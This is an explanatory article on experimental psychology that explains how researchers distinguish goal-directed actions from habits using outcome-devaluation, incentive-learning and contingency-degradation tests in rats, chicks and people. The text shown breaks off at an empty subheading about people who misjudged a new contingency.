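# How to tell goal-directed actions from habits in animals, people and artificial systems

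## What makes an action goal-directed or habitual

Psychologists who study learning distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. A person or an animal performs a goal-directed action because they expect it to produce a certain result and currently want that result. A habit, in the technical sense, is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the result's current value. The distinction took its present form in experiments on rats, and researchers have since applied it to people and artificial systems.

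The usual illustration is a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever. At first the rat presses the lever only occasionally. An experimenter then arranges for presses to deliver food pellets, and the rat presses more often. There are two possible explanations. Each pellet may have strengthened a link between the surroundings and the movement, so that being in the chamber now triggers pressing and the rat need not think of food. Or the rat may have learned that pressing yields food, and it presses because it wants food. The philosophy lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* presents this case as a trick question, because the pressing alone cannot show which explanation is right. Watching for longer does not help, because under either explanation the rat will keep pressing as long as it wants the food and the lever delivers it.

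Both explanations are much older than the experiments that distinguished them. Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from puzzle boxes, gave the classic statement of the first in his law of effect (1911). He proposed that when a rewarding outcome follows an action, it strengthens the connection between the stimuli present at the time and the action, so that those stimuli later elicit the action. On this view the outcome strengthens the connection but is not part of what the animal learns. In the 1930s Edward Tolman argued instead that rats in mazes learn what leads to what, and use this knowledge, which he called expectancies, to get what they want. Rats that had learned a maze by swimming through it made almost no errors when they later had to run, which is hard to explain if they had learned a chain of movements. Thorndike's followers could usually find some further stimulus to explain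 such a result, and the dispute continued for decades. In the early 1980s Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues found a way to test between the two explanations. After training rats to press a lever for food, they changed the food's value away from the lever, then checked whether the rats still pressed. By 1985 Dickinson had concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on how it was trained. *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience* describes this work as the seminal contribution to how neuroscientists now use the word "habit".

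### The vocabulary of conditioning

In Pavlovian learning, one event signals another regardless of what the animal does. For example, after a bell has been paired with food several times, the bell alone makes the animal salivate. In instrumental learning, the animal's own behaviour produces the event, as when pressing a lever delivers a food pellet. The event that an action produces during training is called its outcome, which is food for a rat and often money for a person. In extinction, the experimenter stops delivering the outcome, and responding gradually declines. Extinction is also useful as a test condition, because a rat that receives no pellets cannot learn anything new about their value by pressing.

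Experimenters rarely reward every press. On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of responses. For example, the animal may be rewarded for exactly every 20th press, or for one press in 20 on average. On an interval schedule, only the first response after a delay is rewarded. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare the ratio schedule to foraging from a source that never runs out, and the interval schedule to gathering nectar, which regenerates over time after an animal uses it up.

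Ratio and interval schedules give very different returns on extra effort. For a ratio schedule, Perez and Dickinson write Y = nB, where Y is the rate of outcomes, B is the rate of responding and n is the probability that a response produces an outcome. If n is 1/20, a rat that goes from 20 presses a minute to 40 goes from one pellet a minute to two. For interval schedules, a widely accepted form is Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the average delay and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. If t is one minute and a is 1, the same increase in pressing raises the yield only from about 0.95 pellets a minute to about 0.98. On an interval schedule, the longer the rat has waited, the more likely its next press is to produce food. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues found in *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies* that people respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval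 schedules. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that animals learn what their actions cause from the correlation between how much they do and how much they get. If he was right, the schedule affects what a rat learns about the effects of pressing as well as how fast it presses.

### The belief and desire conditions

Since Dickinson's work in the 1980s, researchers have set two conditions for goal-directed action. The action must depend on a representation of what it causes (the belief condition) and on the current value of that outcome (the desire condition). The belief and the desire must also combine to produce the action. Dickinson later wrote, in a passage Butterfill (2022) quotes in *Lecture 02*, that a goal-directed process influences behaviour in a way that "rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal".

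The chapter *Actions and Habits* (2018) adds that, for an action to be goal-directed, any effect of a change in the outcome's value must depend on the relation between action and outcome. A rat that has come to dislike its pellets might press the lever less merely because the chamber now reminds it of something unpleasant, which would not be evidence that it knows what the lever does.

A behaviour can depend on a desire for something without depending on a belief that the behaviour will produce it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and that pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The bird then went onto an omission schedule, in which a peck cancels the food. At first it pecked on every trial and lost the food each time. Without food, the stimulus lost its attraction and the bird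 stopped pecking. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and the cycle will often continue indefinitely.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that animals on such schedules still get food some of the time, perhaps often enough to sustain a false belief that approaching the food produces it. The cycling counts against this objection, because the pecking returned after a run of trials on which the bird held back and got fed, which should have corrected the belief. The demonstration did not test whether the pecking depended on the value of the food, but Pavlovian responses often do depend on the value of the outcome, as Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) note in *Hierarchical Action Control*. A drop in responding after the outcome loses its value is therefore not proof of goal-directed control.

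Clean examples of the opposite case, knowledge without the matching desire, are harder to find. The nearest is an experiment that Bernard Balleine published in 1992 and that *Animal emotion* summarises. Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never met before. He then deprived some of them of food and tested them all in extinction. The hungry rats pressed no more than the rest. Rats in another group, which had eaten the food while hungry before the test, did adjust their pressing to its higher value. The first group presumably knew just as well what the lever produced, but they had not yet learned that the food was worth more when they were hungry.

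It would be wrong to call the first group's pressing a habit, even though it met the belief condition and failed the desire condition when measured against bodily need. Heyes and Dickinson use a parallel case, in which rats shifted from hunger to thirst, as an example of how an experimenter can get a false negative by manipulating the wrong variable. The relevant variable is the value the animal attaches to the outcome, which a new bodily state may not change until the animal has consumed the outcome in that state.

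Not everyone likes defining goal-directed action in terms of beliefs and desires. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, keeps the idea of a goal but treats the belief and desire criteria as adding some unnecessary theory. Balleine and Dezfouli use neither term and define an action as goal-directed if its performance is sensitive to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. Their definition and the belief and desire criteria call for much the same laboratory tests. They differ over how much passing a test reveals about the animal's mind, which is a philosophical question that the tests can't settle.

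### Habit in the laboratory sense

A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers and that does not adjust to the current value of its outcome. The standard explanation is a stimulus–response association, a link from the situation to the response that contains no representation of the outcome. Balleine writes in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that goal-directed actions depend on their consequences, while habits depend on what precedes them. He adds that habits form slowly, take little mental effort and are hard to withhold once something in the environment triggers them.

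The laboratory definition of habit is much narrower than the everyday one, and narrower than some other scientific ones. Health psychologists often ask people to report how automatically they do something, while skill researchers measure how fast they do it. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, observe that many such approaches give no clear threshold at which a goal-directed action becomes a habit. The laboratory definition gives one, but it excludes much of what people call habit.

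How often an action is performed doesn't determine whether it is goal-directed or habitual. A commuter who checks the train times every morning may do so only for the information, and skip it on the day she works from home. In a cinema study that Butterfill cites, people with strong habits of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than people with weak habits, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. Both groups were presumably familiar with popcorn, but dislike did little to hold back the habitual eaters.

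Automaticity is more closely related to habit, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* rejects equating the two as too simple. It looks instead at what the behaviour varies with, regardless of whether the person is paying attention. A man who drinks a beer after work to get drunk would accept another drink with the same effect. If his drinking is habitual, it varies more with the time and place than with his desire to get drunk.

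Practice can improve both goal-directed and habitual actions, so speed is evidence of practice but doesn't show which kind an action is. Balleine and Dezfouli report that with experience people and animals start their responses sooner and move faster, and such speed commonly accompanies habits. But a good typist is also fast and hardly attends to single keys, even though what she types still depends on what she wants to write.

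Reflexes can be innate or learned. An innate reflex, such as withdrawing from a painful stimulus, needs no learning. An animal learns a Pavlovian response when one event signals another, and it need never have produced the outcome by its own action. Like habits, Pavlovian responses don't depend on whether the response causes the outcome, but many of them differ from habits by weakening when the outcome loses its value. An experimenter who changes only the causal relation between response and outcome could easily confuse Pavlovian responses with habits.

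A response may involve some representation of an outcome and still be insensitive to the outcome's value, which makes the definition awkward to apply. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that had learned two responses for two foods, in strict alternation, and had then stopped responding in extinction. A free delivery of one food brought back the response that had usually followed that food in training. Devaluing the food did not weaken this effect, so the food must have been acting as a cue and not as a goal. *Actions and Habits* classifies responses of a related kind, those elicited by a sensory expectation of the reward, as habits.

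The definition also identifies habits by their insensitivity to value and causation, but an animal can be insensitive to these for other reasons. It may be confused, or have forgotten which lever yields which food. *Stimulus control of habits* therefore accepts sensitivity to value and causation as a good criterion of goal-directed action, but finds insensitivity much less convincing as a definition of habit.

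### One action, two processes

So far "habitual" and "goal-directed" have described actions, but strictly they describe the processes behind actions. This distinction helps explain one of Dickinson's results. After experimenters devalued the food, rats pressed the lever less, but they did not stop. Butterfill presents this as a puzzle, because devaluation should not have reduced habitual pressing, and rats whose pressing was goal-directed should have stopped once they no longer wanted the food. The puzzle disappears if both processes were driving the pressing. Dickinson recalled in 2016 that he and his colleagues had noticed the residual pressing at the time and speculated that it was habitual.

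Dual-process theory generalizes that suggestion. It holds that a goal-directed process and a habitual process can both contribute to the same instrumental action. The pellet strengthened the link between the chamber and pressing because the rat wanted pellets during training. A habit therefore reflects what the animal used to want, but the habitual process has no way of registering that the animal no longer wants it.

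Theorists disagree about how the two processes combine. Perez and Dickinson propose that each adds some strength to the response, and the total determines how much the rat presses. A more common view is that the processes compete, in some versions with a third process arbitrating between them. Balleine illustrates how one process can suppress the other with a driver who is cruising along without much thought, sees a police car in the mirror and at once begins to drive deliberately. But he and Dezfouli now favour a collaborative account, in which a stimulus first calls up a candidate action and an evaluation of its outcome then allows or blocks it. Some contributors to the collection introduced by *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* treat habit as part of a single system of action control.

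An intermediate result fits both views. Watson and colleagues point out that each press might be wholly habitual or wholly goal-directed, with the animal switching rapidly between the two. The total for a session would then look the same as if every press were a steady blend of both. If a rat halves its pressing after devaluation, the value of the food affects its behaviour, but so does something else. Calling its pressing "a habit" is reasonable shorthand only when that other influence is much stronger than the food's value.

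## Testing whether an action depends on the value of its outcome

In Dickinson's outcome devaluation test, the experimenter lowers a food's value away from the lever, then checks whether the rat still presses. A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less, while one that was pressing out of habit should carry on.

### The procedure step by step

During training, the experimenter usually rewards only some presses. A rat that has received food for every press stops pressing soon after the food stops, which leaves too few presses to measure in the later test. Watson and colleagues consider this a limitation because it makes the test hard to apply to actions that are rewarded every time, such as switching on a light, which is a good candidate for a habit.

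Next, the experimenter devalues the food with the lever absent. In the classic version, the rat eats the food and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that makes it ill. After several pairings, it eats much less of the food. The lever has to be absent because a rat that fell ill after pressing might learn to avoid pressing without knowing what pressing produces.

The rat then goes back to the lever for a test in extinction. By now it has had the chance to learn, on separate occasions, that pressing produces this food and that the food is bad. It has never received the food for pressing since the food became bad. If it presses less than a suitable control rat, it has presumably combined what it learned on the two occasions, which it could not do with a stimulus–response association alone.

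This inference would fail if the lever kept delivering the devalued food during the test, because both explanations would then predict a decline in pressing. A rat that began pressing out of habit, without expecting the food, might also press less after tasting it, since an outcome that is no longer rewarding stops strengthening the habit and an unpleasant one may suppress the response. Balleine reports that rats pressing out of habit do adjust rapidly once a press delivers something noxious.

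Tests with and without feedback can also give different results for the same animals. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged the insular cortex, a brain region that deals with taste, in rats. They then devalued a food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. The damage weakened the effect of devaluation on the rats' actions, but only in extinction, when the actions produced no food. They concluded that the region has a role in remembering what a food is worth. A rat needs that memory less when it is tasting the food.

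Testing in extinction can hide an effect of value, because pressing declines during the test whatever the food's value. If control rats made 30 presses in the first five minutes and rats with a devalued food made 15, but both made two in the last five, someone who analysed only the last five minutes would find no effect. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend showing how responding changed over the whole test, which researchers don't always do.

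In the final step, often called the reacquisition test, the lever delivers the food again. This shows whether the food still works as a reward. If a rat that pressed steadily in extinction now works hard for the food, the devaluation probably failed. If it slows down once the food arrives, the devaluation worked, and habit is one possible explanation for its earlier persistence, but not the only one.

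### Adams and Dickinson's experiment and its controls

Every rat presses less in extinction, so a fall from the training rate does not by itself show that devaluation reduced pressing. The experimenter needs a comparison group that went through the same events, except that the food earned by pressing was not devalued.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with a second food. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received the other whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then used illness to devalue the earned food in group D–N and the free food in group N–D. Group D–N pressed less than group N–D in the extinction test. Dickinson (1985), quoted in *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, concluded that "the laboratory rat fits the teleological model", meaning that knowledge of the relation between the action and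 its goal controlled the pressing.

The free food helps rule out some simpler explanations. Illness might make rats sluggish or wary of eating in general, but both groups had been ill and both had come to dislike a food. The chamber might also become unpleasant because it reminds the rat of the food it associates with illness, but if both foods arrive in the same chamber, this should happen in both groups. The groups differ in whether pressing had produced the food they came to dislike, so the explanation has to include the relation between pressing and that food.

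Another control is to teach each rat two actions for two outcomes and devalue only one outcome. A rat might pull a chain for sucrose solution and press a lever for food pellets. After the pellets lose their value, the experimenter offers the lever and the chain together in extinction. A rat that knows which action earns which food should mainly press less, whereas a tired, frightened or less hungry rat should do less of both. The chamber is associated equally with both foods, so a general reaction to the chamber can't explain a preference for one action over the other.

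The two-action design is excellent for demonstrating goal-directed action but much less useful for studying habits. Watson and colleagues note that habits do not emerge when animals train on more than one relation between a response and an outcome. Experimenters who want to see a habit therefore tend to use a single action, and lose the within-animal comparison that makes the two-action design convincing.

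Many human studies score the test by subtracting responses for the devalued outcome from responses for the valued one. If one participant makes 20 responses for the valued outcome and 10 for the devalued one, and another makes 100 and 90, both have a difference of 10. Yet the first responds half as often for the devalued outcome, and the second almost as often. Watson and colleagues recommend normalising the score so that it doesn't simply reflect how much someone responds. One way is to divide the difference by the total number of responses, which gives 0.33 for the first participant and 0.05 for the second.

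### Devaluing by illness or by satiety

Illness and satiety both make a food less attractive, but an aversion produced by illness attaches to a particular food, so the experimenter can wait for the rat to recover and test it when it is as hungry as it was in training. However, the aversion may be incomplete, or may not carry over from the place where the rat learned it to the test chamber.

Feeding the rat one food until it has had enough is quicker, and the devaluation is temporary, so the experimenter can test the same animal twice, devaluing a different food each time. However, the rat responds less in the second test because it has already been through extinction once, so the first test contributes more to the average. Watson and colleagues warn that this imbalance can distort the result if the rat prefers one food.

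The rat learned to press when it was hungry, so feeding it until it is full also changes its state from training. This may act like a change of surroundings and shift the rat from habitual to goal-directed control, in which case the test would reduce the habit it was meant to detect. Watson and colleagues say that habit researchers generally use taste aversion, and that the choice of method can determine whether a study finds a habit. If a rat presses less when full, that is therefore weak evidence that it had no habit the day before, when it was hungry.

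### The pressing that remains after devaluation

The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment still pressed the lever to some extent for the devalued food. Dickinson thought this remaining pressing was habitual because it was "impervious to outcome devaluation". Making the pellets repulsive while the lever was absent would not undo a link that the pellets had strengthened during training.

*Actions and Habits* proposes that the two processes add together. If so, the drop in pressing after devaluation measures the goal-directed part, and the pressing that remains measures the habitual part. For example, if control rats press eight times a minute and rats with a devalued food press three times, the goal-directed process would account for five presses a minute and habit for three.

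That calculation overestimates habit. The remaining pressing is better treated as an upper limit on the habitual part, because other things can keep a rat pressing. A rat that still eats a few of the pellets has some reason to press for them. Watson and colleagues also raise the possibility that a rat that notices the lever has stopped working tries it a few more times to find out what has changed. An average of three presses a minute could also come from a group in which some rats stopped and others carried on as before.

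Dickinson's reading predicts that more training should leave more of this remaining pressing, because rewards would have further strengthened the link that produces it. These alternatives don't obviously predict the same thing. The prediction is one reason researchers went on to study overtraining. From the 1981 experiment alone, habit was a reasonable guess about the remaining pressing, but the evidence that the rats were partly goal-directed was much stronger because it rested on a difference between two groups.

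### Incentive learning

The devaluation test works only if the rat knows that the food has lost its value, and rats often don't know this. An animal learns what an outcome is worth in a new motivational state by consuming it in that state, a process that Dickinson and Balleine (1994) named incentive learning in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*.

Hunger is the simplest case. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then reduced their hunger. This had no detectable effect on pressing in extinction unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. The same holds when hunger increases. In an experiment by Balleine, rats that first encountered a food when full did not press more for it when hungry.

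Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, show in more detail what the animals are missing. They trained 28 rats to press for a sweet or starchy solution while water was freely available. Half the rats had drunk the solution when thirsty, before and after training, and the other half had drunk it only when not thirsty. For the test, the experimenters made half of each set thirsty, which gave four groups of seven. At the end of training, the groups averaged between 4.2 and 6.2 presses a minute. According to a statistical analysis, these differences did not explain the test results.

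In extinction, thirsty rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty pressed reliably more than the other groups. Equally thirsty rats without that experience pressed no more than rats with plenty of water. An older theory, that bodily needs energise behaviour in general, predicts that both thirsty groups would press more.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay then let the lever deliver the solution again. Both thirsty groups pressed substantially more than the others, and their earlier experience made no reliable difference. So the inexperienced rats found the solution just as rewarding once they got it, but in extinction they had relied on its value to them when they were not thirsty.

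A further experiment used two levers, one for sucrose and one for maltodextrin, a starch derivative. Each rat had drunk one solution when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. When the rats were later thirsty and could choose between the levers in extinction, they favoured the lever for the solution they had drunk when thirsty. This repeats the two-outcome control and shows that the effect depended on knowing which lever earned which solution.

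#### Illness can leave the old value in place

It is less obvious that an animal would need to learn about a food that has made it ill. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes two accounts. In the first, the food becomes a signal that illness is coming, so a single bout of illness should be enough to reduce pressing. In the second, the illness leaves a latent connection that the rat discovers only when it next tastes the food and finds it disgusting.

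Earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson favoured the second account. Thirsty rats pressed for sucrose in a single session and then received lithium chloride. Only rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less in extinction. Adams and Dickinson may have got their effect without a separate tasting stage because they paired the food with illness several times, so the rats could discover at the second meal that it now disgusted them.

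Robert Rescorla got a different result when he trained rats to press a lever for one outcome and pull a chain for another. After one of the outcomes was followed once by illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the layout of the chamber made the difference. In their earlier studies, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. Illness reduced panel pushing immediately but left lever pressing unchanged until the rats had tasted the sucrose again. Rescorla's rats did not have to push a panel, so their lever presses and chain pulls were closer to the reward.

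Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, with the order reversed for half of them. Eight rats received lithium chloride to make them ill immediately after their only session with sucrose. The other eight, the controls, received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. In extinction (a test without sucrose) the next day, the first eight performed the second action less often than the controls but the first action just as often. When sucrose was available again, they soon reduced both. In a second experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately after the sucrose, and half of them then tasted it again. Tasting it reduced the first action in extinction and had no further effect on the second.

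Their explanation is that Pavlovian learning strongly influences responses close to the reward, and that these responses can change as soon as the animal's state does. Actions further from the reward depend on the value the animal has learned from experience. The sample was small, but the explanation fits the earlier results with hunger and accounts for most of the disagreement with Rescorla.

The same distinction applies to an experiment that *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts with incentive learning. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water, which the rats hated. When the experimenters later made the rats salt-deficient for the first time, the rats approached the lever eagerly before they had tasted the salt in that state. The rats had never had to do anything to produce the salt, so their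 approach was a Pavlovian response. Dickinson and Balleine had said that Pavlovian motivation doesn't require experience of the outcome in the new state, so the result fits their account, although it seems at first to contradict it.

#### A goal-directed rat that looks habitual

An action that persists after its outcome is devalued may not be a habit. Suppose an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for sucrose, makes it ill once after it drinks sucrose, and tests it the next day. The rat presses at the normal rate in extinction, but it less often visits the place where the sucrose arrives, and it soon stops pressing when the lever delivers sucrose again. These results suggest that the rat dislikes sucrose and presses out of habit. However, the first action in the experiment by Balleine and colleagues showed much the same pattern, and in their second experiment that action changed once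 rats had tasted the sucrose again.

The reacquisition test cannot distinguish a habitual rat from a rat with an outdated value for the sucrose, because both will slow down when the sucrose arrives. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to let some rats taste the sucrose again, away from the lever, before the extinction test. If those rats press less in the test, they were using knowledge of what the lever produces. If they still press at the normal rate, habit becomes a much better explanation.

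Checking whether the devaluation worked can itself change the result. Offering the rat some of the food before the extinction test gives it the experience it needs to learn that the food is now worth less, whereas offering it after the test is too late to affect the result. Two laboratories that differ only in when they make this check could reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of rat.

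### Reading a result

A drop in responding can also be misleading evidence of goal-directed control. Niv, Dayan and Joel (2014) trained hungry rats to press for sucrose solution, using an extensive procedure known to promote habits, and then made them thirsty instead of hungry. In extinction, these rats pressed less than rats whose state had not changed. Balleine holds that the general level of arousal or drive also affects how strongly an animal performs a habit, so the drop may not reflect goal-directed control. With only one action, it is hard to tell this general effect from a specific change in the value of sucrose.

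A rat that has not learned which action earns which food can also look habitual. It may dislike one food intensely but have no reason to prefer either lever, so it will respond equally on both. An experimenter can check for poor learning by testing similarly trained rats with a method known to reveal goal-directed control, or by seeing whether the rats can use the foods to choose correctly in another task. Small animal studies also often lack the statistical power to treat "no difference" as a finding, as Watson and colleagues point out.

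The table applies when the experimenter compares the devalued action with an appropriate control. Failed devaluation also matters in studies of people, who may still want an outcome after the experimenter has tried to make it worthless.

| Result in extinction | What else the experimenter finds | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| The action for the devalued food falls, and the action for the other food does not | The rat rejects the devalued food | Goal-directed control, at least in part |
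| The action falls but does not stop | The rat rejects the food completely | Goal-directed control plus something else, probably including habit |
| The action does not fall | The rat still eats the food and works for it when it returns | Failed devaluation, which says nothing about habit |
| The action does not fall until the rat has consumed the food in its new state | The action then falls in a further extinction test | Goal-directed control using an outdated value |
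| The action does not fall even after that experience | The rat rejects the food, and similar rats with less training do reduce the action | Habit is the leading explanation |
| Both actions fall equally | The rat is also less active or less interested in other rewards | General loss of motivation |
| The rat performs both actions equally | It prefers one food but shows no sign of knowing which action earns it | Failure to learn which action earns what |
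| The action falls only when the food returns | The rat has not consumed the food in its new state beforehand | Habit or an outdated value, which this test cannot tell apart |

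## Testing whether an action depends on what it causes

The devaluation test changes the value of an outcome but not the link between action and outcome. Experimenters can also keep the food just as attractive and change how much getting it depends on pressing the lever. If food comes just as readily without pressing, a rat that presses because pressing produces food should press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing, at least for a while.

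### Contingency and free rewards

Psychologists call the dependence of an outcome on an action a contingency. They usually measure it as the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets food in 60% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the other seconds. ΔP is then 0.6. If food also arrives in 60% of the seconds without a press, ΔP is 0 and pressing makes no difference. If food arrives in 90% of the seconds without a press, ΔP is −0.3 and each press lowers the rat's chance of getting food.

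The second probability is easy to overlook. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing always sees the light turn green, but if the lights run on a timer, they would have changed anyway. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* makes the general point that knowing how likely an action is to produce an outcome is not enough to justify the action. The animal must also consider how likely the outcome is without it.

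Contingency degradation means weakening or reversing this dependence after training. Giving free outcomes lowers ΔP towards zero. Making the outcome more likely when the animal doesn't act than when it does makes ΔP negative. On a strict omission schedule, like the pigeon's, acting cancels the outcome and ΔP is −1.

ΔP is hard to control when an animal can press at any time, because there are no separate trials on which it did not press. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, solved this by treating each second as a trial, with one probability of reward if the rat pressed and another if it did not. Hammond trained 57 rats to press for water with a high positive contingency, then moved them to a weaker, zero or negative one. The rats pressed less when the contingency fell.

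Hammond points out that the fall in pressing at zero contingency could not have been extinction, because water followed a press exactly as often as before. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Thorndike's law of effect. If water strengthens pressing whenever it follows a press, pressing should have stayed strong.

A defender of Thorndike could reply that free water might strengthen whatever else the rat is doing when it arrives, such as waiting by the spout, which leaves less time for pressing. The extra water also makes the rat less thirsty. To test these explanations, experimenters use the two-action control from devaluation studies. In 1998 Balleine and Dickinson described rats that pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. When one of the foods was also given free, the rats cut back mainly on the action that earned it, which neither explanation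 predicts.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* uses the same design and expresses each action as a percentage of its rate before degradation. This accounts for the possibility that a rat presses more often than it pulls to begin with. However, free pellets may make a rat tire of pellets in particular, which would accidentally devalue them. Testing the rat later, when it is hungry again and neither action produces food, would help to rule this out.

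### Excluding Pavlovian approach

Changing the contingency can also reveal that a behaviour never depended on its consequences. A hungry animal may walk to a food bowl in order to eat, or because the bowl is a Pavlovian signal for food and attracts the animal regardless of what walking achieves. Normally the two explanations predict the same behaviour, because walking towards a bowl brings the animal closer to it.

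Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway in which walking towards food could move it further away. Light sensors tracked a hungry chick, and a motor moved its food cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. A chick that started 10 cm from the cup and walked 5 cm towards it ended up 15 cm away. To eat, it had to walk away from the cup instead, and the cup would reach it after it had walked 10 cm. For 20 control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

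Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. The control chicks succeeded on 94% of trials when everything they could see moved with the cup, and on 99% when only the cup moved. The other chicks succeeded on 22% and 35% respectively, and many of them persistently chased the cup away. When Hershberger switched off the tracking on the last day, all four groups reached the cup on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks that had failed were not too weak or frightened to feed.

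Psychologists who study goal-directed action often treat the chicks' behavior in the reversed runway as Pavlovian approach. Hershberger instead explained it as a failure of feedback control. On his account, the chick intends to see the cup looming larger, and it automatically moves its legs to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the reversed runway, each correction made that difference bigger. Both explanations imply that the chicks did not choose which way to walk based on what walking caused.

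However, one chick learned to sidestep along the runway facing the wall, and to lower its head when a piece of shiny tape above the cup came into view. It succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away like the others. When only the cup moved, chicks often learned to walk to a marker on the wall where the cup would meet them, then got worse again as they began turning to the cup too early. The chicks were only four days old when training began and had hardly walked before, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an older animal could learn.

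The same problem arises when a rat presses a lever. If the lever has become a signal for food, the rat may approach and paw at it, and some of that pawing will count as pressing. One solution is to use a lever or pole that the rat can push left or right. The experimenter rewards some rats for pushing left and others for pushing right. The pole is in the same place and signals food equally well for all of them, so attraction to it cannot explain why the two groups push in different directions.

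This excludes Pavlovian approach but not habit, because reward could have strengthened a leftward push without the rat knowing what the push produces. To exclude habit, the experimenter still has to change something after training. If left earns pellets and right earns sucrose, the experimenter can give the rat free pellets and see whether it pushes left less often. Dickinson and colleagues published good evidence in 1996 that consequences directly control lever pressing in rats. Researchers who study people rarely make such checks, partly because they usually tell participants what to press.

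### Reversing the contingency in people

Free rewards are a poor test of habit in people because pressing a key takes almost no effort. In a task described in *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*, pressing the space bar earned 20 pence 60% of the time. In later blocks, money also arrived without a press, first with a probability of 30% and then 60%. ΔP, the probability of a reward with a press minus the probability without one, therefore fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0. Pressing still doubled the chance of being paid when ΔP was 0.3, and even at 0 a person lost nothing by continuing to press.

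Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, raise this problem about a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder. In that study, *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) found that patients judged contingencies as accurately as healthy people but pressed more when the causal link was weak. They concluded that the patients' behaviour did not reflect what they knew. But the extra pressing occurred mainly when ΔP was low but still positive, when pressing was still the best way to earn money.

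Molinero and colleagues therefore tested people with a negative contingency in three preregistered experiments. Participants saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once in each one-second window. During training, pressing earned coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing now earned them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Over a two-minute test block, someone who pressed in every window would earn about 72 rewards on average, compared with about 108 for someone who never pressed.

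People trained on three consecutive days. Each person practised with one shape, the overtrained cue, for about four times as many blocks as with another, the standard cue (24 and 6 blocks in the first experiment). If practice builds habits that this test can detect, people should have found it harder to stop pressing for the overtrained cue than for the standard cue. The table gives the mean number of presses per one-second window.

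| Experiment | Participants | Standard cue: training, then test | Overtrained cue: training, then test | Bayes factor for no effect of overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.88, then 0.36 | 0.90, then 0.38 | 7.14 |
| 2 | 57 | 0.88, then 0.63 | 0.92, then 0.62 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 147 | 0.91, then 0.38 | 0.91, then 0.40 | 2.63 |

People pressed much less in the test, at about the same low rate for both cues. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The value of 7.14 in the first experiment means that its results were about seven times as likely if overtraining had no effect as if it made people persist. The value of 2.63 in the largest experiment is weak evidence on its own.

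These comparisons pool two tests per person, and the first test might have taught people to watch for changes in the second. Molinero and colleagues therefore also compared people whose first test used the overtrained cue with people whose first test used the standard cue. The first experiment gave weak evidence of more persistence with the overtrained cue (p = 0.062), but they had not planned this analysis in advance. They ran the third experiment largely to check this result, and it did not recur (Bayes factor of 4.54 in favour of no effect). In the second experiment, the same comparison gave a Bayes factor of 8.33 in favour of no effect. This result is the least confounded of the three because the participants had not met a negative contingency before their first test.

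In the first and third experiments, people also practised a third shape for only two blocks and were tested on it on the first day. They pressed more for this shape than they later did for the overtrained one (0.48 against 0.38 in the first experiment, and 0.62 against 0.40 in the third). Habit is an unlikely explanation, since this shape had the least practice. People may have become better at noticing a reversal after experiencing one. The second experiment fits that explanation, because its participants had no early test and pressed at 0.62 to 0.63 on the third day.

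#### People who misjudged the new contingency

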